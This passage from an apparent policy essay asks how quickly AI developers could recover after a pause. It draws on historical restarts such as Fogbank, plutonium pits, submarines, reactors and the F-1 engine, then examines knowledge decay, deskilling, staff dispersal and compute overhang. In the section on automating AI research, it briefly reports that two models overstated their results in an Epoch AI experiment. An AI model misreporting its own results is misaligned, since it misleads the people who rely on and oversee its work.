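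The law set yearly targets for Los Alamos that began at 10 pits for fiscal 2024 and rose to 30 for fiscal 2026. How well the lab is doing against them is hard to tell. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the lab had met them, NNSA said the answer was classified.

After Rocky Flats closed, the government still had the designs, thousands of finished pits, and a working plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos whose staff handled the metal regularly. That was enough to make a few pits, but not to make 80 a year, which takes floor space, trained workers and many gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Liang reports that difficulty buying gloveboxes has caused delay.

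The government also did not always want pits urgently. It proposed new plants and canceled them, and it let the line at Los Alamos lapse after 2012. The 11 years from the 1996 order to the first stockpile pit are therefore a better measure of how long it takes to relearn how to make a pit than the 37 years since Rocky Flats closed. Even those 11 years include the time Los Alamos spent fitting production into a research building.

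### Submarines and reactors

Britain never entirely stopped building nuclear submarines, but it let the work decline. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness began its last Vanguard-class missile submarine in 1993 and did not begin the first Astute-class attack submarine until 2001. In between, its workforce, once well over 10,000, fell to a few thousand. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own design staff and given more responsibility for design to the contractor, which had not led a submarine program before.

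The British submarine HMS *Astute* entered service in 2010, 13 years after the contract. By 2009 the program was 57 months late, and the first three boats were £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. Lost skill was only part of the reason. The contractor had also promised too much for the price and was using 3D design software that its engineers had never used for a submarine. The program began to recover after 2003, when the ministry put in more money and the yard brought in engineers from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept building submarines.

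Later Astute boats were not built any faster, and some took longer. The last submarine of the previous attack class took less than five years from keel to service, while the Astutes have mostly taken between nine and 12. The government deliberately added some of that time, accepting a higher price for each boat, so that the yard would not face another gap before starting on the next missile submarines.

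Nuclear power stations have had even longer delays. France began building the last reactor of its original program in 1991 and its next one, Flamanville 3, in 2007. EDF, the state-owned utility, expected to finish in about five years for €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, after 17 years, and put the construction cost at about €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. In a 2019 official inquiry, the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz blamed a general loss of skill in the French nuclear industry, along with an unrealistic first estimate and a design that was far from complete when construction began. Welding was a particular weakness, and welders had to redo joints in the main steam pipes, including some that had become very hard to reach.

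Nobody started building a reactor in the United States between 1978 and 2013. The two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about 10 and 11 years instead of the planned four or so, and they cost more than $30 billion, at least twice the original estimate. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

Comparison with China helps separate lost skill from other causes of delay. Chinese companies had been building reactors continuously and usually finished established designs in five or six years. They needed about nine for the same new models that France and Georgia built, so the unfamiliar designs added three or four years even for an industry in good practice. The Georgia units took only a year or two longer than the Chinese ones, so the 35 years without a construction start explain surprisingly little of their construction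 time. Flamanville took eight years longer than its Chinese counterpart, and lost skill probably explains more of the delay there. The comparison is rough because regulation, labor costs and management also differ between the countries.

### The moon rocket's engine

NASA still has the plans of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the moon, despite a popular story that it lost them and so could never build another. The drawings are on microfilm at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and a federal archive in Georgia holds about 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. In the late 1960s, Rocketdyne, which built the first stage's F-1 engines, also ran a program to record how it had made them, in case anyone wanted to restart production.

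The drawings are incomplete, however, because the welders and machinists who built each F-1 largely by hand made small adjustments that never reached the official plans. To understand the engine, a group of young engineers at Marshall took apart surviving examples around 2012 and scanned the pieces to make a computer model. In January 2013 they fired the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel pumps, about 40 years after an F-1 had last flown.

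Nobody has tried to rebuild the whole F-1 engine, so we don't know how long it would take. Two companies proposed a modern version for a later NASA rocket, but they planned to simplify the design greatly and use newer manufacturing methods. Many of the original suppliers had gone, and there was little reason to bring back the 1960s way of making each part. An AI company that lost the know-how behind a 2026 training run might also do better to work out a new method than to recover the old one.

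### When the people stayed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the fall of 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and the United States tested underground in Nevada two weeks later. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history before the end of October.

That was a very fast restart after almost three years. During the moratorium, both countries kept their weapons laboratories open and their designers at work, and Los Alamos even carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields. The skills that went unused were mainly in preparing and measuring full-scale explosions, and they came back at different speeds. American teams took nearly eight months to begin a large series of atmospheric tests, which required ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific. Part of the delay was due to President Kennedy's reluctance to resume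 such tests.

The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since September 1992. Congress required a program, known as stockpile stewardship, to maintain the country's warheads without testing. The government has paid for very large lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers, partly to check the weapons and partly to keep scientists in practice. A designer who was 30 at the last test is now 64, so most designers who learned through testing have retired or soon will.

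Some evidence suggests that better explicit knowledge has made up for part of the lost practice. In 2000, Los Alamos could not show convincingly with its computer models that a substitute for Fogbank would work. By 2007, according to GAO, the models had improved enough for the agency to develop a substitute and plan to certify it without an explosive test. The number of people with test experience was shrinking over the same period.

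Some people doubt this is enough. Buffett, a US Air Force officer, argued that older designers pass on their skill by working closely with younger ones on real designs. She found that Livermore neither encouraged this nor had a good system for recording what its experts knew. In a more recent review, GAO reported that many of the program's research facilities are decades old.

No one can be sure how much skill the stewardship program has preserved, because the United States has not introduced a new warhead design since the W88 in 1989. The next one, the W93, will draw on designs that the country tested before 1992. President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025, but Liang reports that NNSA had not decided on its next steps by February 2026. So far, the program has shown that a government can keep its weapons laboratories staffed and working for 34 years without nuclear tests,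 but not how quickly they could resume testing.

### Which restarts were slow?

| Case | Length of gap | What survived | Time to recover | Delay or extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 10 years | Some records, a pilot plant | 8 years from the decision, about 2 from the new plant's opening | 1 year, $69 million |
| Plutonium pits, first restart | 7 years to the order | Designs, a plutonium laboratory | 11 years to the first pit | Output of 10 a year at most |
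| Plutonium pits, second restart | 12 years between stockpile pits | The same laboratory | 80 a year unlikely before the mid-2030s | Over $22 billion for one plant |
| Astute submarines | 8 years between first steel | Shipyard, part of the workforce | 13 years from contract to service | Nearly 5 years, £1.35 billion |
| Reactor at Flamanville | 16 years between construction starts | Operating reactors and their staff | 17 years | About 12 years, four times the cost |
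| Reactors at Vogtle | 35 years between construction starts | Operating reactors and their staff | 10 to 11 years | About 7 years, at least twice the cost |
| F-1 engine | About 40 years since last flight | Drawings, notes, spare engines | Nobody tried; one part fired | None |
| Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | Almost 3 years | Laboratories, designers, test site | 2 weeks underground, 8 months in the atmosphere | Little |
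| Stockpile stewardship | 34 years so far | Laboratories, test data, trained staff | Nobody has tried | Unknown |

The length of the gap does not predict the rebuild time very well. The effort to make pits took 11 years after a seven-year gap, while the work at Vogtle took 10 or 11 years after a 35-year gap. The one very quick recovery followed the shortest gap, but it was also the only one in which nearly the whole team had stayed. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the speed.

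Needing to build a new plant is a better warning sign of a slow rebuild. Fogbank and both pit restarts took a long time largely because they needed buildings and equipment that met newer safety rules, and in nuclear power the plant is itself the technology being rebuilt. AI companies would mostly avoid this delay unless governments shut down or destroyed their chips.

Restarting is also harder when the product changes at the same time. The yard at Barrow was relearning how to build submarines while it introduced a new design and new software, and the reactor builders restarted with designs that nobody had finished building before. AI developers would find this harder to avoid, since they would have little reason to train the old model again. A cautious developer could reduce the risk by first repeating an old training run whose results it already knew. This would take time and money, but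 it would show whether the team could still do its old work before anything else changed.

Some industries discover their mistakes much later than others. A faulty weld at Flamanville could go unrepaired for years, and the Fogbank engineers discovered their main problem only as the deadline approached. A training run usually shows signs of trouble within hours or weeks, and a developer can restart from an earlier saved copy. Quick feedback doesn't restore lost skill by itself, but it lets people relearn sooner and at lower cost. Defects in a model's values or behavior may be an exception, since they can stay hidden even when the training metrics look good.

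Recovery is easier when someone else has kept in practice. Electric Boat rescued the Astute program, and navies that returned to battleships after the interwar limits had shipyards that were still building other large warships. After a pause in one country, companies there could hire people from abroad. A worldwide pause would remove that option, because no foreign team that complied would have trained a frontier model in the meantime.

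Management matters as much as any of this. NNSA knew how risky Fogbank was and had a sensible plan, but it withdrew the pilot plant's funding and gave nobody the authority to settle the argument about safety rules. An unrealistic schedule will also make a restart late, even if no knowledge has been lost.

### The restarts that nobody investigates

These cases overrepresent technology that was hard to rebuild, because auditors write reports about programs in trouble and journalists remember that the United States apparently forgot how to make part of its own warhead. GAO audited two warhead programs and focused on two of their most significant technical challenges. The W76 has thousands of other parts, and we hear nothing about the ones that factories made again without difficulty.

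Some large restarts went well. Lockheed built its last U-2R spy plane in 1968, reopened the line in 1979 and flew a nearly identical aircraft in 1981. It finished the first version of the C-5 transport plane in 1973, won an order for 50 more in 1982 and began delivering them in early 1986. Lockheed's L-1011 airliner provided some of the best evidence of forgetting, but in both of these restarts the company was building something close to a proven design and had gone on making other aircraft in the meantime. Neither restart is well known, although the gaps in production were about as long as Fogbank's.

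Selection can also hide failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison of bomb programs includes only those that succeeded. It omits Iraq, for example, which bought much of the equipment but still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. There is also no overrun to report when an industry has lost so much that nobody thinks a restart is worth trying, as with the F-1.

Smooth restarts probably outnumber such hidden failures, because companies often reopen production lines and rarely try to revive something that looks hopeless. If so, the typical recovery is quicker than the table suggests. The testing moratorium is the closest match for an AI pause of one to three years in which developers kept their teams and let them run smaller experiments. It suggests a delay of weeks or months. If a pause lasted 10 years or more and the teams broke up, the slower cases would be more relevant. They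 suggest that rebuilding would take several years, although AI developers might need less time because they could keep their data centers and would learn of most mistakes quickly.

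## Which parts of AI know-how could be lost?

To restart after a pause, a frontier developer would need its model weights, code, training data, experiment logs and written training recipes. It would also need people who can keep a very large training run going, judge which ideas are worth testing, and work well together.

The table gives rough judgments of how well each of these would last in a company that survives on revenue from its existing models, loses some staff every year, and is allowed to run only small experiments.

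| What the developer holds | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged, but with dated knowledge | Unchanged, but may need new software to run |
| Code | Runs as before | Needs work to run on new chips | Useful mainly as a reference |
| Training data | Lacks the latest year | Usable, needs new material | Usable, hard to collect again if lost |
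| Experiment logs | Fully useful | Readable, but fewer people can explain them | Partly obsolete |
| Written recipes | Nearly current | Sound for old models and chips | A starting point |
| Skill with very large runs | A little rusty | Weak without rehearsal | Mostly gone |
| Research judgment | Good | Good at small scale, doubtful at large scale | Depends on new people |
| Working relations | Mostly intact | Patchy | Gone |

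### Files, logs and recipes

At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. The main threats to a company's files are legal and organizational. A court could order it to delete data, a license for copyrighted text could expire, or the buyer of a bankrupt company could decide its old experiment logs were not worth keeping. Code goes out of date faster than data because engineers write it for particular chips and software libraries.

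Training software can record details by default, including those that, like the impurity in Fogbank, nobody knows are important. For each run, it can save every setting, the exact code version, the order of the data and the error at each step. If an engineer in 2030 repeated a small experiment from 2026 and got a different error curve, these records would help find the cause.

Logs are worse at preserving reasons than actions. A log might show that somebody halved the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), but often not what that person had noticed or which other remedies the team had rejected.

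Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is essentially software engineering. To the extent that this is right, AI developers stand to lose much less know-how than shipyards did, because the code they produce is itself a written record.

Some recipes are also public and would survive even if every frontier company closed. The OpenRSI Index, a set of tests for AI research agents, takes its tasks from open model-development projects. Its sample pretraining task uses 18,432 H100-hours per run. Even if each H100 performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is a generous assumption, a run would use less than 7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1. American companies publish much less about their largest runs, so more of that knowledge would be lost if they closed.

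### Keeping a very large run going

Large training runs break down often, and repairing them used to take a lot of human attention. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips in late 2021, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, but only three needed significant manual work. The rest were handled by software, which a company can store.

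AI agents can do some of the remaining repairs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. The agents solved every engineering problem they met except one bug in their own software, which the researchers patched. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

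Still, four machines are far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips. The hard problems in a frontier run are those no repair script covers, such as an error curve that slowly rises for no obvious reason, and some of them appear only at full scale. One wrong decision can waste millions of dollars of computing. People who had not made such decisions for three years would probably want some rehearsal runs before a full-scale one, and after ten years few of them would still be in the job.

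### Can existing models hold the know-how?

A model can learn skills that nobody has written down as rules if its training data include enough examples of skilled people at work. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skill, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) describe a company that gave 5,172 customer-support workers an assistant trained on text from its top performers. Workers resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved 30 percent more. They kept part of the gain when the assistant was down, so they had apparently learned some of the top performers' know-how through the model.

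A frontier developer could train a model on its own chat messages, code reviews and incident reports in the same way. But building AI models is less repetitive than customer support, and the evidence is mixed on how much of it current models can do.

AI models do best at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as preparing training data and training language models. A separate agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the models and experts only had to design them and interpret the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the humans.

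The tasks gave quick, clear scores, which frontier research often does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two older models fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than humans at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the human ones.

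Models do worse when they must decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote two papers, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both. Each agent dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), models wrote research proposals from the literature up to 2025, which were compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

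AI models also fall short on an organization's everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning projects. The leading models averaged 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that newer models still did not meet the group's standard for employees.

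Another Epoch AI experiment comes closer to what a restart would require. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and both overstated their results. Two newer models also fell short of the paper's score, although they seemed to have memorized the paper in training. Fable 5 still did not match the score when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

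In this case, a written recipe and a capable model were not enough to reproduce the result. The paper may have left out something its authors knew, or the models may have been poor at carrying out a method they could read about. Either problem could affect a company that hoped to replace its engineers with stored recipes and models, although one technique is a very small sample.

After a pause, a developer would first need to regain its old performance, and it could measure its progress against old results. That work is more like Jaffe and Sherburn's scored tasks than like open-ended research, so models should be more useful for rebuilding than for going further.

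Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also argue that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. If so, the tests may soon understate what models can do. But a pause would largely stop the improvement, and a model that could not manage a research project at the start of the pause probably still could not at the end. Better tools and longer thinking might help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by about 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain included zero.

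### How a stored model goes out of date

In 2029, a model stored in 2026 might write code for an old version of a library or recommend a method that researchers had since shown to be worse than another.

A model can use search to look up most of the facts it is missing, such as the details in a chip's manual or a new law. Missing skills are harder to make up for if they take many examples to learn. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI would be largely useless in a new programming language until people had written plenty of code in it. That is probably too pessimistic, because a model can read the manual and learn from error messages. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, found that Google's Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But Fable 5 struggled with the paper it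 was given, which is a reason not to expect too much from reading alone.

Small updates to the weights could add more. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If a model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, training it on ten billion tokens of new text, more than all of English Wikipedia, takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for a training run, though inspectors might count an update as part of the original, much larger run. A rule that reserved all computing power for customers would prevent such updates.

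After one year, search and an occasional update should be enough for most purposes. After ten years, the model would have to look up almost everything about the hardware and software it was working with, so it would be slower and make more mistakes, even though it could reason as well as before.

### Losing skill by delegating

Engineers get less practice as models take over more of their work. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. The lost practice would do little harm in a pause that left the models in service. If a pause cut off access to them, engineers would have to code by hand, which some of them would not have done for years.

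Many controlled studies have found that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and they did not finish significantly faster. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40 percent. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

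Using AI can weaken people's unaided performance within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) ran trials with 1,222 people, in which they took away an AI assistant after about ten minutes. Its users then solved fewer arithmetic and reading problems, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right afterward, compared with 48 percent of those who had used AI. Knowledge at Wharton describes a chess-training study in which people who could ask AI for help whenever they liked still played worse weeks later.

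Other trials had the opposite result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain persisted a week later. The gain was concentrated among those who had used AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. AI with a guide to asking good questions raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations, but AI without the guide had almost no effect.

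Most of these people were learning something new, whereas frontier engineers already have their skills. There is less evidence on whether experts lose skills. Riva and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who began to use AI routinely during colonoscopies. Afterward, the share of procedures without AI in which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. But the study was observational, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that an earlier randomized trial had found no benefit from this kind of AI, which makes it odd that doctors would come to depend on it. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, senior lawyers with AI access did better on a later task without it, while juniors showed no average gain.

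*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites aviation as the best-established precedent for skill loss through automation. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. In AI development, the equivalent skills would be noticing that a training run is going wrong and working out why. The paper found no causal evidence yet on whether software engineers lose skill in this way.

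Delegation may also reduce the number of people who learn the trade. Brookings cites US payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16 percent in relative terms, while employment of older workers in those occupations was stable. If frontier companies followed the same pattern, a ten-year pause could end with a shrinking group of people who remembered how to work without AI and very few successors.

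Companies could counter this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed over less of their thinking to AI when they got feedback on how they were using it. Engineers could also regularly practice working without AI, as pilots practice flying by hand, although a company that paused only briefly might not think it worth the time.

### Where would the staff go?

If governments capped the size of training runs, most researchers would probably stay in the field, because they could still train smaller models and improve products. If all computing power had to be used to serve customers, people who train models might switch to making inference cheaper or look for other software jobs. A ban on algorithm research would give them a stronger reason to leave for finance, biotechnology or robotics, though some might turn to safety research. If governments also deleted the model weights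 or shut down the chips, companies would lose most of their revenue and have to lay people off.

AI researchers already change employers quickly, partly because California law voids most noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for a startup, Thinking Machines Lab. These moves spread know-how within the industry, even though the old employer loses some of it.

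During a pause, the same movement would be more likely to destroy know-how. Researchers who went to a hedge fund, or to another AI company that was also obeying the pause, would keep up their programming and statistics but lose practice with large training runs. Many might come back afterward if the pay was good enough, but they would still need time to learn how their new employer worked. Brookings argues that part of senior expertise is judgment about a particular organization, which cannot come from outside.

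Teams would break up faster than the workforce shrank. If 15 percent of researchers left the field each year, 61 percent would remain after three years and 20 percent after ten. But a five-person team would have a 44 percent chance of staying intact for one year and a 9 percent chance for three, assuming that people left independently. If only 5 percent left each year, 86 percent of researchers would remain after three years and 46 percent of such teams would be intact. Paying people to stay would therefore preserve working relationships best if companies kept whole teams rather than just their most famous researchers.

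### If the weights were deleted

Deleting the frontier weights would take away the models that help engineers with their work. The many models with published weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, would remain because people all over the world have copies. Suppose a developer lost its frontier weights but kept its chips, code, data and logs, and the government later allowed it to train an equivalent model.

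| Step | Team intact | Team dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Hire people and get the chips and software working | 0 to 1 month | 3 to 6 months |
| Check and restore the training data | 0 to 1 month | 2 to 4 months |
| Carry out small rehearsal runs | 1 month | 2 to 4 months |
| Pretrain the model | 2 to 3 months | 3 to 5 months |
| Post-train it | 2 to 3 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Test its safety and performance | 1 month | 1 to 2 months |
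| Total | 6 to 10 months | 15 to 27 months |

Most of these figures are guesses, but arithmetic supports the pretraining figure. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, takes about 87 days. The table allows more time for a dispersed team because its first attempt might fail. Assuming an intact team is realistic only if the pause is short or somebody pays to keep it together.

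Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent, could be the hardest part to repeat. Developers now use existing models to write training examples, grade answers and look for faults. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with sparing its staff several weeks of work on the post-training of a smaller model. Without its old models, a team would have to use weaker public ones or train temporary substitutes, unless it had saved enough of the old models' examples and grades. If its engineers had also come to depend on those models for coding, every step could take longer than the table suggests.

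The history of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a rough check on the longer estimate. Musk founded it in March 2023 with researchers from other AI companies. In February 2025, 23 months later, it released Grok 3, its first model to rival the best available at the time. xAI also had to build a data center, which the developer in this example would not need to do. But its recruits' skills were up to date, and the rest of the industry was working at full speed.

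A model retrained on the same data with the same code would probably not be an exact copy of the old one. Different chips and small changes in the order of calculations can slightly alter a training run, so two models with nearly the same scores may behave differently in unusual situations. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests, even if the old model had passed them all.

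## How much more computing power would be waiting at the end?

After a pause, a developer might have many times as much computing power as before, or slightly less. The world's stock of AI computing power changes each year as new chips are delivered and old ones fail or are retired. Analysts usually count the stock in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s, so the stock can grow through more chips or better ones.

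### Growth and wear

Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, but growth has slowed. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, quarterly deliveries were rising about sixfold a year. Since 2024 they have risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the whole stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year it measured. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin.

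Part of the growth comes from better chips. An H100 does about 3.2 times as many operations a second as the A100, which Nvidia introduced two years earlier, but it costs about twice as much and draws 75 percent more power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that better chips would multiply the world's computing power by 1.35 a year and higher production would multiply it by 1.65. Actual growth has been faster. A switch to a new chip can also suddenly increase the computing power delivered. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) found that their total computing power doubled, because more of them were a newer model.

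We know less about how chips wear out. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, and companies assume different lifespans in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These figures partly reflect when a chip stops being worth the electricity it uses, which depends on how good newer chips are. So if new chips became scarce, owners would keep old ones longer.

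Physical failure seems to be slower. Meta attributed nearly 60 percent of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to problems with its chips. If each of those problems had destroyed a chip, the chips would have failed at a rate of about 10 percent a year, but many chips work again after a restart or a repair. Heavy use over several years might raise the rate.

Wear matters little during a boom. When the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, chips less than two years old make up about 85 percent of it, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not deduct retirements. Wear would matter much more in a pause that slowed deliveries.

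### The calculation

Set the stock at the start of the pause to 1. If it grew by a factor of 2.6 over the previous year, it was about 0.38 a year earlier, so the year's deliveries came to about 0.62. Suppose that owners lose 10 percent of their computing power each year, a rate between the likely rate of physical failure and the rate at which companies now replace chips. Then

stock next year = 0.9 × stock this year + next year's deliveries.

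The table applies this rule to three situations, with two versions of the first. The delivery assumptions are guesses, explained in the following sections.

| Situation | Deliveries in years 1 to 5 | Stock after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building continues on trend | 1.54, 3.85, 9.6, 24, 60 | 2.4 | 15 | 94 |
| Building continues, but growth slows | 1.04, 1.75, 2.96, 4.99, 8.42 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 18 |
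| Investment slumps | 0.42, 0.28, 0.38, 0.51, 0.69 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Chip production stops | None | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Doubling the loss rate to 20 percent a year lowers the computing power available after five years from 18 to 16 times the starting level if building continues at the slower rate, from 2.5 to 2.0 times in the slump, and from 0.6 to 0.3 times if production stops.

### If customers keep paying and building continues

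If the recent trend continued, deliveries in the first year would be 0.62 × 2.5 ≈ 1.54, and the stock would reach 0.9 + 1.54 = 2.44. In the second year, deliveries would be 3.85, and the stock would reach 0.9 × 2.44 + 3.85 = 6.04. The stock would be 15 times its starting size after three years and 94 times after five.

The five-year figure is not credible. Deliveries in the fifth year would be 98 times as large as in the year before the pause. If each chip improved by a factor of 1.35 a year, it would be 4.5 times as powerful after five years, and the industry would still have to buy about 22 times as many chips. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. At constant prices per chip, spending would have to rise to about $22 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of current world output.

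The second row of the table assumes that the number of chips delivered rises by 25 percent a year and that each year's chips are 1.35 times as good as the last, so the computing power delivered grows by a factor of 1.69 a year. The first year adds 0.62 × 1.69 = 1.04, which brings the stock to 1.94. Annual spending would triple in five years to about $3 trillion, which is still a lot for an industry that is not allowed to build better models.

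At least at first, companies would have a use for the new chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so a company that could not train new models could use the chips to sell more access to its existing ones. But some of today's demand comes from people finding new uses for each better model, and a pause would end that source of new demand. Demand might keep growing for a few years as businesses caught up with what existing models can do, then level off.

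The first training run after a pause could also be larger than growth in the stock suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the computing power used to train notable models has increased by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, faster than the stock is growing now. Developers can outpace the stock for a while by obtaining a larger share of the world's chips or by using more of their own for training. The leading companies still have room to do both, because they use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had as much computing power as 20 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

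After three years, a developer that doubled its share of a stock six times as large would have 12 times its old computing power. It could also double its share without a pause, so only the sixfold growth in the stock counts as hardware overhang.

### If investment slumps

Investors are paying partly for models that do not exist yet. If a government barred the next generation, they might cancel many chip orders. In the table's slump scenario, chip deliveries fall by half in the first year, as companies still accept some of what they had already ordered, and by half again in the second, then stay at a quarter of their old level.

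New chips still improve by a factor of 1.35 a year. First-year deliveries are 0.62 × 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.42, so the stock rises to 1.32. Second-year deliveries are 0.62 × 0.25 × 1.35² = 0.28, so the stock reaches 0.9 × 1.32 + 0.28 = 1.46. It keeps growing because even a quarter of the old number of chips more than replaces the losses. If chips also stopped improving, the stock would be about 1.3 after five years and would eventually level off at about 1.5.

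A severe slump would therefore leave a modest overhang. The chips already in use would survive the slump, since they cost little to run compared with their purchase price. An H100 and its share of the building draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which at eight cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,000 a year, or 4 percent of the chip's price of roughly $25,000. If its owner went bankrupt, somebody else would probably buy the chip at a discount and keep it running.

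### Would the money come back?

Some opponents of a pause expect much worse than a slump. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI progress, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in chips) and rising investment. Moore's law depends on the general progress of civilization, but investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the market. On this account, AI progress looks exponential mainly because spending keeps rising. If a pause broke the momentum, restarting would be difficult, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter" (a long period in which funding dries up), with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

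The industry's finances make a slump plausible. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or spend their savings to keep building at the same rate. In October 2025 alone, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion of outside financing for a single data center in Louisiana. A ban on better models would give lenders reason to charge more or stop lending, and companies with large debts would cut construction first.

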